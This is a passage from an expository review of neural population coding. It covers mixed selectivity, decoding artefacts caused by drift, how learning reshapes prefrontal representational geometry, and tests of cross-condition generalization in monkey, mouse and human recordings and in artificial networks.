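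Drift can also make a neuron look mixed if the contexts come in blocks. Suppose the electrode loses a purely picture-selective neuron around the switch from context 1 to context 2. Its recorded rates are 10 for picture A and 20 for picture B in context 1, and zero for both in context 2. The picture appears to matter in only one context, which would show up as an interaction in an analysis of variance. Here pseudosessions do help, because many other block sequences would produce similar interactions for the lost neuron.

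In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much apparent mixed selectivity comes from related variables. They imaged neurons in the hippocampus of 16 freely exploring mice and tested each neuron against 17 behavioural variables, including position, speed, head direction and contact with objects. Many of the 17 variables change together. Counting each neuron once per session, 25.8 percent were selective for at least one variable, and 19.0 percent of those seemed selective for two or more.

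The method can separate related variables s₁ and s₂ using conditional mutual information, I(r; s₁ | s₂), which measures how much information s₁ adds about the neuron's activity r once s₂ is known. This measure is zero if the activity depends on s₂ alone. After the full procedure, the number of neurons selective for two or more variables fell from 1,480 to 868. Pospelov and colleagues conclude that correlations among behavioural variables explained 41.4 percent of the apparent mixed selectivity.

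That percentage refers to neurons that first appeared selective for several variables, not to all recorded or all selective neurons. It also depends heavily on rules that the team set in advance, using preliminary analyses of its own data. If a neuron was selective for two variables that closely overlap, the rules kept only one. For example, freezing is a kind of rest, and speed defines whether a mouse is walking or running. Much of the fall therefore comes from no longer counting overlapping descriptions of behaviour twice.

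No rule applied to 260 pairs of related variables, so the team used conditional mutual information for these. Both selectivities survived in 92.7 percent of the pairs, which suggests that correlated behaviour rarely accounted for the mixing in this group. Some of the surviving mixing may still be spurious, because the method can control only for variables that the team measured. In a check with synthetic neurons that each followed a single variable, 4.5 percent still appeared mixed after the procedure, compared with 11.2 percent of the real selective neurons.

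The significance tests in this study use circular shifts, which move part of a recording from one end to the other. Harris found that this method can produce false positives because it creates a sudden jump where the ends meet. Using misaligned recordings, Pospelov and colleagues estimate that only 2 to 3 percent of the associations they accepted are false.

The 41.4 percent figure cannot be applied to the prefrontal study of 24 conditions, because that experiment combined every pair of objects with both tasks, whereas an exploring mouse's position, speed and direction are closely linked. Unmeasured movements could still have differed between the experiment's conditions, as whisking does in the example above. The number of readable groupings would then be correct, but some would be readable because the animal moved differently, not because its neurons combined objects and tasks.

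### An artefact and an incidental combination compared

In a hypothetical experiment of 400 trials, the context alternates in blocks, and the recorded neurons' activity drifts over time but does not respond to the context. A decoder still reads the context with 90 percent accuracy on held-out trials. The researcher draws 99 new block sequences and retrains the decoder on each, and it reaches at least 90 percent accuracy on 38 of them. The p-value is (38 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.39, so the test gives no evidence that the neurons carry information about the context.

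In the other experiment, the picture and the context are drawn at random on every trial. The researcher records the pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed neurons of the first table, with the noise assumed earlier. A decoder reads the XOR of picture and context with about 85 percent accuracy. That is lower than in the first experiment, but accuracy on the 99 redrawn sequences stays close to 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, because redrawing the pictures and contexts breaks their connection with the neural activity. None of the redrawn sequences comes near 85 percent, so the p-value is 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 sequences.

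The XOR can still be decoded above chance because the neural activity carries information about it, whether or not the animal has ever needed that information. A better null model of this kind would not change the result, because the test only detects whether the activity and the label are related.

To judge whether the XOR is special, the researcher can instead compare its decoding accuracy with that of random labellings of the conditions, like the coin-toss labels described earlier. Four conditions allow too few groupings for this comparison, but the 24 conditions of the prefrontal study can be split into two equal groups in more than a million ways. Researchers who probe artificial networks also use random labels as a control.

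## How learning changes which variables can be decoded

Most of the recordings discussed so far come from animals that had already practised their task, so they cannot show whether training creates the readable groupings or removes some of them. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, followed two macaques from their first session with a new rule. Early in training, a decoder could decode every feature the experimenters varied, including one that never mattered. Later, decoding was less accurate for most of these features but as accurate as before for the combination that predicted reward.

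### An XOR rule learned from scratch

On each trial, a monkey kept its gaze on the centre of a screen while a blue or green stimulus appeared, followed by a square or a diamond. Reward followed, for example, blue with square and green with diamond, but not the other two combinations. Only the combination of colour and shape (their XOR) predicted reward. The shape was also either narrow or broad, but its width never affected reward.

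The task did not require the monkeys to report anything, so Wójcik and colleagues judged learning by how often the animals ended a trial by looking away before the outcome. The monkeys abandoned unrewarded trials more often than rewarded ones, and this difference grew over training (r = 0.56, p < 0.01).

The team recorded 376 neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex, over 17 sessions with one monkey and 10 with the other, and divided the sessions into four learning stages. They advanced the electrodes before every session to reach new cells, so each stage contains different neurons, pooled across sessions and animals. Trials came in random order, so the kind of slow drift that produced false decoding in the previous section cannot explain why a decoder could read colour, shape or width.

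The table compares decoding accuracy in the first and last stages, with p-values from one-sided tests for a fall.

| What the decoder read | Relation to reward | Change from stage 1 to stage 4 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Only in combination with shape | Fell | 0.029 |
| Shape | Only in combination with colour | Fell | < 0.001 |
| XOR of colour and shape | Predicted it | No significant fall | 0.813 |
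| Width | None | Fell | 0.032 |
| Mean over 35 dichotomies | Mostly none | Fell | 0.01 |

Two-sided tests would roughly double these p-values, putting colour and width just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence for a fall is therefore stronger for shape and for the mean than for width.

The last row shows shattering dimensionality, measured as average accuracy over all balanced dichotomies of the eight combinations of colour, shape and width. If a population carried the XOR perfectly and nothing else, a decoder would be right every time on the XOR, 75 percent of the time on 16 other dichotomies and 50 percent of the time on the remaining 18, for a mean of about 63 percent. A population with full dimensionality and little noise would score close to 100 percent. The fall in the mean is not independent of the falls in the rows above, because losing colour, shape and width also makes many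 other dichotomies harder to decode.

### Width, a feature with no use in the task

Width never helped to predict reward, so it is a clearer case of a useless variable than the ignored colour in Mante's experiment, which the monkeys needed on other trials. Yet a decoder could read width from prefrontal cortex early in training. An experimenter who had recorded only those early sessions might have concluded that prefrontal cortex represents width for use in the task.

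Decoding a single feature does not require nonlinear mixing, so the early result shows only that information about a visible feature reached the recorded area. The monkeys also had no way of knowing in advance that width was irrelevant, so at the start they had as much reason to attend to it as to colour or shape.

The XOR could also be decoded in the first stage, but the monkeys may already have learned something about it by then. That stage covers the first five sessions of one monkey and the first three of the other, or roughly 9,500 and 2,500 trials, so the animals may have begun to expect reward on the rewarded trials. Because the XOR coincided with reward, its decoder may also have relied on different signals at different times, such as a mixture of colour and shape early on and the expectation of reward later. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*,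 which compares the same recordings with artificial networks, leaves out the reward period because of this overlap between the XOR and reward.

### From random to minimal selectivity

To find out how individual neurons had changed, Wójcik and colleagues fitted each neuron's firing rate with a sum like the one used earlier for two binary variables:

rate = β₀ + β₁ × colour + β₂ × shape + β₃ × XOR + noise

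The coefficients β₁, β₂ and β₃ make each neuron a point in a space with three axes. The team compared the resulting cloud of points with two models:

- In the random model, the three coefficients vary independently and by the same amount, so the cloud is round. A decoder can read colour, shape and the XOR equally well.
- In the minimal model, only β₃ varies, so the cloud is a line along the XOR axis. A decoder can read the XOR but not colour or shape.

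Wójcik and colleagues derived the minimal model by finding the selectivity that makes the XOR easiest to read out for a limited amount of firing. Artificial networks that they trained with a heavy penalty on firing converged on this selectivity, while networks trained without the penalty kept random selectivity. The networks received the XOR as an input, so the result explains why a circuit might stop encoding colour and shape but not how it computes their XOR.

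The comparison uses the covariance matrix of the coefficients, which records how widely each one varies and how they vary together. If D is the average distance between two such matrices, the distance from the random model is

d = [D(data, random) − D(random, random)] / [D(minimal, random) − D(random, random)]

A value of 0 means that the data are as close to the random model as two random populations are to each other, and a value of 1 means that the data are as far from the random model as the minimal model is.

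In the first two stages, the neurons did not differ significantly from the random model (p = 0.316 and 0.999). They did differ significantly from it in the third and fourth stages (p = 0.028 and p < 0.001), where they were also closer to the minimal model than random populations would be (p = 0.004 and p < 0.001). Selectivity in the first stage may still have had mild structure that the test missed, because each stage has only about 94 neurons on average.

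The neurons probably had not reached the minimal model by the end. The four combinations of colour and shape can differ along at most three directions. The main direction would account for a third of the variance if colour, shape and the XOR contributed equally, and for all of it under the minimal model, where only the XOR matters. Its share rose from 46.6 to 58.1 percent, although noise also lowers this figure.

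### New colours and an older set of recordings

In the second experiment, Wójcik and colleagues added two new colours, pink and khaki, which followed the same rule. One had the same meaning as blue and the other as green. The team presented trials with old and new colours in random order and recorded another 356 neurons.

This experiment removes the overlap between the relevant variable and reward. Before the shape appeared, the monkey could not know whether reward was coming. Only the context mattered, meaning which of the two shape rules the colour indicated. The colour's set (old or new) was irrelevant, as was the XOR of set and context. Between the first and last stages, decoding of the set (p < 0.001) and of this XOR (p = 0.023) fell, while decoding of context did not change significantly (p = 0.383). Decoding of width fell further.

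This time, selectivity was not random in the first stage, when many neurons distinguished old colours from new ones. Wójcik and colleagues interpret this as a response to novelty. Selectivity was close to random in the second stage (p = 0.42) and then moved towards the minimal model. Some of the fall in decoding of the set could therefore come from the new colours becoming familiar, whether or not the monkeys had learned what they meant. Familiarity might also have affected the results of the first experiment, where every stimulus was new at the start.

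Recording depth may also have influenced the results. The team advanced the electrodes by at least 62.5 micrometres before each session, so by the seventeenth session the electrodes were at least a millimetre deeper than in the first, and the later recordings may have come from different layers of cortex. Decoding of the XOR stayed steady, so the recordings had not simply deteriorated, and depth alone would not predict the return to random selectivity after the new colours appeared. But the team did not follow the same neurons through learning, which would have been the most direct test.

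The team also reanalysed older recordings from four monkeys, made before and after training on a match-to-sample task. In this task, the monkey sees two shapes in turn and reports whether they are the same, which is the negation of an XOR. Correct "match" and "non-match" responses both earned reward, which separates the rule from reward. Training again moved selectivity towards the minimal model. But the monkeys viewed the shapes passively before training and had to respond to them afterwards, so this comparison combines the effect of learning with that of doing the task.

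### A study in which nonlinear mixing increased

Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, seem to report the opposite. They used recordings from the same laboratory as those in the reanalysis, but included a version of the task in which monkeys compared the locations of two stimuli, as well as the shape version. They classified a neuron as nonlinear mixed if an analysis of variance showed a significant interaction, meaning that the neuron's preference among locations or shapes changed depending on whether the second stimulus matched the first. A neuron that fired more for matches, whatever the stimulus, did not count.

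In the 2020 preprint of the study, Dang and colleagues report that training on locations raised the share of such neurons from 6.2 to 12.3 percent while the second stimulus was visible. The share rose most in mid-dorsal prefrontal cortex, from 8.2 to 21.8 percent. Training on shapes had no significant effect (5.8 percent before, 6.7 percent after). About 5 percent of neurons would pass the test by chance, so the pre-training figures are weak evidence that untrained neurons mixed these variables.

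The share of nonlinear mixed neurons also did not depend on the task's complexity. It was 4.4 percent when monkeys had to remember both shape and location, and 4.1 percent when only shape mattered. Unlike the study of 24 conditions, Dang and colleagues did not find less nonlinear mixing on error trials, but they had few error trials and acknowledge that their test could easily have missed a difference.

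Training can also make more neurons pass such a test without changing what they respond to. Qi and Constantinidis (2012), in *Variability of Prefrontal Neuronal Discharges before and after Training*, found that firing generally varied less from trial to trial after monkeys had learned a working memory task, and less noise makes real effects easier to detect. Lower variability cannot fully explain the rise in the mid-dorsal region, because the share of purely selective neurons there fell slightly over the same period.

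### Whether the two studies conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different properties. In a population of 90 neurons, 30 might respond only to colour, 30 only to shape and 30 only to the XOR of the two. A third of the neurons would be nonlinear, and the population would span three dimensions. If training turned all 90 into XOR neurons, the nonlinear share would triple and the dimensionality would fall to one. The number of nonlinear neurons can therefore increase while the number of readable groupings decreases.

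The studies also start from different lists of variables, so the same neuron can fall into different categories in the two analyses. If the two shapes in a pair are coded as −1 and +1, and s₁ and s₂ are the first and second shapes shown, then match status is m = s₁s₂. Multiplying both sides by s₂ gives s₂m = s₁, because s₂² = 1. So within each pair, an interaction between the second shape and match status is the identity of the first shape.

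| The neuron responds only to | In Dang and colleagues' analysis | In Wójcik and colleagues' analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The first stimulus | Nonlinear mixed | Pure |
| The second stimulus | Pure | Pure |
| Whether they match | Pure | Nonlinear (XOR) |

For example, Dang and colleagues would count a neuron as nonlinear mixed if it fired at 20 pulses per second after shape A and 10 after shape B, and ignored the second shape. Before training, the monkeys had no reason to remember the first location, so part of the rise that Dang's team found with locations could come from neurons that hold it in memory. This cannot account for all of their findings. The team also tested whether neurons responded differently to the same location when it appeared first and when it appeared second, which avoids the ambiguity, and the nonlinear share in the delay period still rose from 2.1 to 6.2 percent.

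The two studies may well agree on shapes. During the delay after the second shape, the share of purely selective neurons rose from 9.0 to 22.6 percent. If many of these neurons signal match status, they are the kind the minimal model predicts. *Anterior-posterior gradient of plasticity in primate prefrontal cortex* gives some support for this from the location task, where training increased the difference between prefrontal responses to matching and non-matching stimuli.

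A real difference remains for the recordings with locations. Dang and colleagues also estimated dimensionality by counting how many components best reconstructed held-out activity. After training, this count rose from 5.7 to 10.3 with locations while the second stimulus was visible, and stayed at 2.7 with shapes. Clearer signals can raise such a count, but this is the best evidence here that training does not always reduce dimensionality. Wójcik and colleagues reanalysed only the recordings with shapes, so applying their random and minimal models to the recordings with locations would show whether the results conflict when the method is the same.

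The studies also differ in timing. Dang and colleagues compared monkeys that had never learned a task with monkeys trained over several months. Wójcik and colleagues' first stage already included thousands of trials on which the stimuli predicted reward. Dimensionality could rise when stimuli first become important and fall once the animal knows which combination matters. If so, each study measured a different part of the process.

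### What random connections leave unexplained

The theory described earlier shows that random connections can make arbitrary groupings readable without learning. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017), in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, tested whether random connections are enough to explain the selectivity of real prefrontal neurons. They used 90 neurons from the recordings with 24 conditions. Of these, 77 had pure selectivity for at least one variable and 46 had nonlinear mixed selectivity. Most of the 46 also had pure selectivity.

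Their model neurons received randomly weighted inputs from groups of cells, each representing one object in one position or one task. The team adjusted the noise to match the recordings and varied the firing threshold and the spread of the weights. No setting reproduced all the measurements at once. When the model had a realistic number of purely selective neurons, it had too few neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity. Its neurons also responded too evenly across conditions, and their preferences were less clustered than in the recordings.

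A simple calculation in the study explains why random weights favour pure selectivity. The neuron in this calculation is either on or off and receives inputs for two binary variables. Its two weights for one variable differ by x, and its two weights for the other differ by a larger amount, y. The neuron responds to a combination of the variables over a range of thresholds of width x, and to the second variable alone over a range of width y − x. Noise acts like a shifting threshold, so the response with the wider range is more robust. Pure selectivity is therefore more robust when y is more than twice x, which happens in about 59 percent of cases with normally distributed weights.

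Lindsay and colleagues then added a form of Hebbian learning, in which connections grow stronger between cells that are active together. Each learning step increased the weights from each model neuron's three strongest input groups by 20 percent, then rescaled all of that neuron's weights to keep their total constant. This tends to move the responses to different conditions further apart relative to the noise, which makes nonlinear responses more reliable. After six steps, the model came much closer to the recordings on every measure. Linear decoders also became better at reading both single variables and combinations of them.

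The recordings all come from trained monkeys, so they show that learning can account for the selectivity but not that learning produced it. The model predicts that training should increase nonlinear mixing and slightly reduce pure selectivity. Dang and colleagues found this pattern in the mid-dorsal region with locations but not with shapes, where pure selectivity increased. The learning rule strengthens whichever inputs are already strong, regardless of reward, so it cannot explain why information about width should fade while the XOR persists. Explaining that requires a signal about which variables matter, possibly combined with a penalty on firing, as in Wójcik and colleagues' networks.

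### Whether unused dimensions are a reserve

Wójcik and colleagues suggest that high dimensionality early in learning lets an animal explore many possible rules. On this reading, the dimensions that a task does not use are spare capacity. If reward had depended on width, or on the XOR of width and colour, downstream neurons could have learned the rule by changing how they weighted existing prefrontal activity. Once the monkey has found the rule, the cortex can drop the unused dimensions in favour of a code that needs fewer resources and is more robust.

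A simpler explanation is that the early activity is just what an untrained circuit produces. Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, showed that a randomly connected network reproduced the selectivity of single neurons seen in decision experiments, and that its activity predicted choices as well as the recorded neurons did. The breadth of early prefrontal activity might also be a by-product of the wiring, which learning then prunes. The two explanations overlap, because Wójcik and colleagues themselves propose that new tasks could initially rely on existing dynamics, before any connections change. The explanations differ on whether the breadth helps the animal learn.

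The existing evidence does not settle this. Untrained prefrontal cortex is not entirely random, since *Local organization of spatial and shape information in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that neighbouring neurons had similar selectivity even in monkeys with no training. Dang and colleagues found a low share of nonlinear neurons before training, so it is also uncertain how much breadth an untrained circuit has. The second experiment with new colours fits either account, because the circuit was untrained on those colours and the monkeys had not yet learned what they meant.

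The 2013 study shows that dimensionality can stay at its maximum after extensive practice, so high dimensionality is not confined to untrained circuits. But the monkeys in that study needed information about both objects, their order and the task, so their high dimensionality may not have been a reserve either. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training a task in parts, or making features relevant only in some blocks, may lead the brain to keep information it does not currently need.

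Changing the rule after training, so that reward depends on width, could separate the explanations. If prefrontal cortex broadens its activity when the animal is uncertain, width should become easier to decode soon after the old rule fails, before the monkey's behaviour shows that it has found the new one. If activity was broad early on only because the monkey was untrained, width should become easier to decode gradually, as the monkey learns the new rule. The stimuli would also need a feature that never predicts reward, because a monkey that had only noticed that width now matters would have no reason to process that feature more strongly.

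A control group that sees the same stimuli equally often, but with reward unrelated to them, could show whether familiarity alone reduces decoding. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* used a similar control, in which untrained mice ran through the maze that trained mice used for a match-to-sample task. The untrained mice saw the same cues but did not have to choose a direction, and the comparison indicated that learning rather than exposure produced the mixed selectivity. Neither control would show that the early breadth helps an animal learn. To test that, researchers would have to reduce the information about one irrelevant feature before training and see whether the animal then learns a rule based on that feature more slowly than a rule based on another.

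## Testing decoders on conditions they were not trained on

As the coin-toss labels showed, testing a decoder on new trials of the same conditions cannot reveal that a grouping is meaningless. A stricter test leaves some conditions out of training and tests the decoder only on those. A decoder that has merely memorized a label for each training condition has no label for the held-out ones. Apart from luck, a decoder can succeed on this test only if the population signals the variable similarly in the training and held-out conditions.

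### Training on red stimuli and testing on blue ones

Suppose an animal sees circles and triangles that are either red or blue. A researcher trains a decoder to tell circles from triangles using only the red stimuli, then tests it on the blue ones. Let s be −1 for a circle and +1 for a triangle, and let c be −1 for red and +1 for blue. One neuron's response follows s, another's follows c, and a third follows the product sc with strength g. Relative to each neuron's average, the responses are:

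- red circle: (−1, −1, g)
- red triangle: (1, −1, −g)
- blue circle: (−1, 1, −g)
- blue triangle: (1, 1, g)

If g = 0, the third neuron does not respond and the four points form a square. The red circle and the red triangle differ only in the first neuron, so the decoder relies on that neuron, which separates the blue shapes just as well.

If g = 1, the points form a tetrahedron. The red shapes differ in the first and third neurons by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the decoder trained on them subtracts the third neuron's response from the first's and compares the result with zero. The result is exactly zero for both blue stimuli, so the decoder performs at chance on them. A decoder trained on both colours would classify the shapes correctly, because it would learn to ignore the third neuron.

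Between these extremes, a decoder trained on red gives the third neuron a weight of −g and outputs 1 − g² for the blue triangle and −(1 − g²) for the blue circle. The table shows the resulting accuracies if each neuron fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the decoder has plenty of training trials.

| Arrangement | Shape, new trials of all four stimuli | Shape, trained on red and tested on blue | XOR of shape and colour, new trials |
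|---|---|---|---|
| Square (g = 0) | 99% | 99% | about 50% |
| Distorted square (g = 0.5) | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| Tetrahedron (g = 1) | 99% | 50% | 99% |

Ordinary decoding of shape gives the same result in all three rows, so it cannot distinguish these arrangements. The distorted square also shows that a population can make every grouping decodable while decoders for some variables still work on conditions they were not trained on. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which a surprisingly wide range of distortions has both properties.

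Bernardi and colleagues measure a decoder's accuracy on left-out conditions, average it over all the ways of choosing which conditions to leave out, and call the result cross-condition generalization performance. With eight conditions, they train the decoder on three from each side of a dichotomy and test it on the remaining two, which they can do in 16 ways. They call a variable "abstract" if its score is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions at random positions.

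A population can score highly without specialised neurons. Rotating the square in population space turns purely selective neurons into linear mixed ones, but it preserves the angles and distances between the points, so the score stays the same. A population can also score highly on one variable by grouping the conditions into two tight clusters, but then it carries no information about any other variable.

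Scores can also fall far below 50 percent. The XOR of shape and colour is true for the triangle among red stimuli but for the circle among blue stimuli. In the distorted square, a decoder trained to classify the XOR using only red stimuli therefore learns to detect triangles, and it classifies only 5 percent of blue stimuli correctly.

### The parallelism score

A decoder trained on red stimuli classifies along the direction from the red circle to the red triangle. It is more likely to transfer if the direction from the blue circle to the blue triangle is similar. Bernardi and colleagues measure this similarity with the parallelism score, which for four conditions is based on the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the example it is

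cos θ = (1 − g²)/(1 + g²)

This gives 1 for the square, 0.6 for the distorted square and 0 for the tetrahedron. With eight conditions, the researcher pairs each of the four conditions on one side of the dichotomy with a different condition on the other side. Each pair gives a direction, and the researcher averages the cosines of the angles between the four directions, taken two at a time, which makes six cosines. There are 24 ways to pair the conditions, and the score is the highest average.

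The parallelism score is quick to compute because it needs only the average response to each condition, not a decoder. It therefore does not account for noise, and it can be perfect even when generalization fails. Suppose two neurons respond to the red circle, red triangle, blue circle and blue triangle with (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 1). The direction from circle to triangle is the same for both colours, so the score is perfect. But a decoder trained on red puts its boundary where the first neuron's response is 1. Both blue stimuli lie beyond that boundary, so the decoder calls them both triangles and scores 50 percent. For the decoder to generalize, the directions for shape and colour must also be nearly perpendicular, as they are in the square.

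### What to compare the score with

To test whether a variable is decodable, researchers often shuffle the condition labels across trials. Shuffling removes the differences between conditions, which makes it too weak a comparison for a generalization test. Conditions at random positions still have their own patterns of activity, so if the noise is low, nearly all trials of a left-out condition fall on the same side of the decoder's boundary. One left-out pair can then easily score 0 or 100 percent by chance, and averaging over 16 choices of pair reduces this variation without removing it. Random arrangements therefore give a much wider spread of scores around 50 percent than shuffled labels do.

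Bernardi and colleagues therefore built a "geometric random model". They moved the centre of each condition's cloud of trials to a random position, rescaled the positions to keep the overall spread between conditions, and rotated each cloud by reordering the neurons separately for each condition. Variables are typically still decodable from such data, so if the recorded data score above the model's range, that is evidence that the conditions are arranged in an orderly way.

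However, the scores of different dichotomies are not independent. As in ordinary decoding, a meaningless grouping can score about 75 percent if it differs from a strongly encoded variable by one swapped condition on each side. A fairly high score may therefore mean only that a grouping overlaps with a variable that generalizes.

### A hidden context in three brain areas

Bernardi and colleagues applied the test to two monkeys that had learned to switch between two contexts. In each trial, a monkey held down a button and saw one of four fractal images. The correct response was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a reward for two of the images and only avoided a time-out for the others. After 50 to 70 trials, the context changed without warning, which reversed the correct response for all four images and changed the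 reward for two of them.

The monkeys usually got the first image after a context switch wrong, but they then performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context. They must have inferred the new rules from the outcomes for other images, rather than relearning each image separately. In the trials that the team analysed, nothing on the screen identified the context, and trials from the same context shared only a tendency to follow one another.

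Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these balanced dichotomies correspond to context, reward value and correct action. The team recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 414 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, which they treat as a second prefrontal area. They first analysed a 900-millisecond window that ended just before the neurons could respond to a new image, when the activity still reflected the previous trial.

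Almost all the dichotomies were decodable in this window, with a mean accuracy of 70 to 75 percent depending on the area, but very few generalized. Context and value generalized in all three areas. Action generalized in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although it was decodable there. The researchers had said in advance that they were interested in these three variables. This matters because about one in 35 dichotomies would exceed their criterion of two standard deviations above chance by luck.

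In the second window, which began 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, mean decoding accuracy rose to about 88 percent in every area. A decoder could read context from dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy on new trials, but it performed at chance on left-out conditions. Decoders for value and action generalized in all three areas. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the neurons were combining context with the image, which the monkey had to do to choose its action, and that this nonlinear mixing disrupted the arrangement. They had too little data to test this in the brief interval when the decision was probably made.

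They also checked whether the decodable groupings required nonlinear mixing. In a simulated population, they placed the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted the lengths of its sides until context, value and action generalized as well as in the recordings. For each area, the real population had a higher mean decoding accuracy than any of its 100 simulations. The mouse cortex study discussed earlier lacked this kind of comparison.

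### Could drift or errors explain the result?

Because the context changed in blocks, slow drift in firing rates could affect the results. If drift added the same amount to a neuron's rate in every condition of a block, the two contexts would differ in the same direction in every condition, which could produce good generalization as well as false decoding. Neither of the team's null models preserves slow changes. However, the context switched many times in each experiment, which reduces the risk. Drift also continues after an image appears, yet in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex context stopped generalizing at that point while remaining decodable. A pseudosession test would still be useful for the hippocampus, where context generalized in both windows.

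On trials where the monkeys went on to make a mistake, the generalization score for context was significantly lower, by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and about 7 in each prefrontal area. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decoding accuracy, which did not change significantly. But accuracy still fell by 5 to 7 points, almost as much as the generalization score did in the prefrontal areas, and the uncertainty in this drop was about three times as large. Generalization was therefore worse before errors, but ordinary decoding may have been worse too.

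### A network trained on two groupings of digits

Researchers have no independent record of which variables a brain has learned to compute, so Bernardi and colleagues also tested an artificial network. They trained it on images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. These are two of the 35 ways to split eight digits into two equal groups, and nothing in the images themselves made either split stand out.

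A linear decoder could read all 35 groupings from the network's last hidden layer, with a mean accuracy of 96 percent, so ordinary decoding did not show what the network had learned. When decoders were tested on conditions they were not trained on, only parity and magnitude, the two groupings the network had to report, generalized significantly.

A decoder can generalize to new conditions even when the variable it decodes is not one of the network's outputs. The team trained other networks by reinforcement on a simulated version of the monkeys' task, in which context was neither an explicit input nor an output. In a considerable fraction of training runs, decoders for context generalized in the last layer. The results varied from run to run, so a task does not fully determine how a network arranges its activity.

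### Two monkeys with the same accuracy and different arrangements

Individual animals can vary in this way too. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that performed the same task equally accurately. On each trial, the monkey looked at a target on the left or right. A vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square meant the monkey should stay with its previous choice, and a horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square meant it should shift to the other target. Whether the cue was a rectangle or a square therefore did not affect the correct response.

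The four cues and two possible previous responses again give eight conditions. Late in the half-second for which the cue was visible, the rule (stay or shift) was decodable in both monkeys:

| | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Decodable, did not generalize | Decodable, generalized best |
| Cue shape | Decodable, generalized best | Not linearly decodable |
| Current response | Decodable, generalized | Decodable, generalized |
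| Reaction time varied with | Cue shape | Rule |

In Monkey 1, decoding of the rule did generalize after the cue disappeared. In Monkey 2, after reducing the noise, the team could still tell the shapes apart by comparing pairs of conditions, so the information was present but not in a form that a single linear decoder could extract.

The current response is the XOR of the previous response and the rule, because "stay" repeats the previous response and "shift" reverses it. Its decoder generalized in both monkeys, but the decoder for the XOR of shape and colour in the distorted square did not. A combination of variables can therefore have its own consistent direction in population space. In the earlier example, this happens when g exceeds 1, meaning that the neuron for the product responds more strongly than the other two.

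Fascianelli and colleagues found the difference between the monkeys in the neural data first, then looked for it in behaviour. Monkey 1's reaction times differed between rectangles and squares, and Monkey 2's differed between stay and shift trials. The differences were small, and the rule's effect on Monkey 1 was borderline significant (p = 0.05), so the behavioural contrast is clearer for Monkey 2. With only two animals, the match between neural activity and reaction times could be a coincidence. Differences in recording sites are a less likely explanation for the neural difference, since decoding in Monkey 1 was similar when the team used only neurons from the region sampled in both animals.

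To get a larger sample, the team trained 80 artificial networks on the task and stopped training each one when it responded correctly on at least 90 percent of completed trials. The less training a network needed, the better shape tended to generalize relative to the rule (r = −0.48 between training length and the advantage of shape). The networks' reaction times followed the same pattern, though less closely (r = 0.39). Monkey 2 had also needed longer training than Monkey 1. These results suggest that the arrangement depends on how an animal or network learned the task, even when its final accuracy does not.

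### Recordings from the human hippocampus

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, which lets researchers record single neurons while the patients perform tasks. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) used such recordings to study how abstract representations arise with learning. They compared the hippocampus with the amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex, and report that these representations emerged in hippocampal neurons during inference. In *The shape of our thoughts*, their account of the work, they conclude that the hippocampus plays an important role in acquiring and using abstract knowledge quickly. The link with inference makes this plausible, but recordings alone cannot show that the patients used this hippocampal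 activity to make inferences.

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients who used a joystick to chase moving prey across a screen. On many trials there were two prey, and the patient chose which one to pursue. The team trained a decoder to tell whether one of the items the patient had to track was on the left or right of the screen, then tested it on another of those items.

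| Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own position | Chosen prey | 73% |
| Own position | Unchosen prey | 32% |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 26% |
| Gaze | Own position | 79% |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 62% |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 44% (not significant) |

The scores of 32 and 26 percent are significantly below chance. Chericoni and colleagues interpret them as generalization with a reversed axis, so that activity that indicates "left" for the person's own position tends to indicate "right" for the unchosen prey. An experimenter can correct for this by swapping the decoder's labels, but a downstream neuron with fixed weights would signal the wrong position for the unchosen prey.

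Transfer needs its own test because a decoder can fail to transfer even when two neural maps are closely related. In these recordings, a linear formula predicted the map of the unchosen prey from that of the chosen prey very well (R² = 0.85 on held-out data), yet a decoder trained on one gave mostly wrong answers for the other. A linear formula can flip or rotate a map to make it fit, whereas the transfer test keeps the decoder's original direction.

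Two features of the study weaken the evidence for a shared format. Chericoni and colleagues compared the scores with those from shuffled labels, so even a chance alignment between two unrelated maps could count as significant. The positions were also correlated, because people steer towards the prey they are chasing and tend to look at it or at their own marker. To separate the effects of the positions, they estimated each neuron's response to all of them jointly. If some overlap remained, it would raise the transfer between a person's own position, gaze and the chosen prey even if there were no shared format.

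### A variable can generalize without being used

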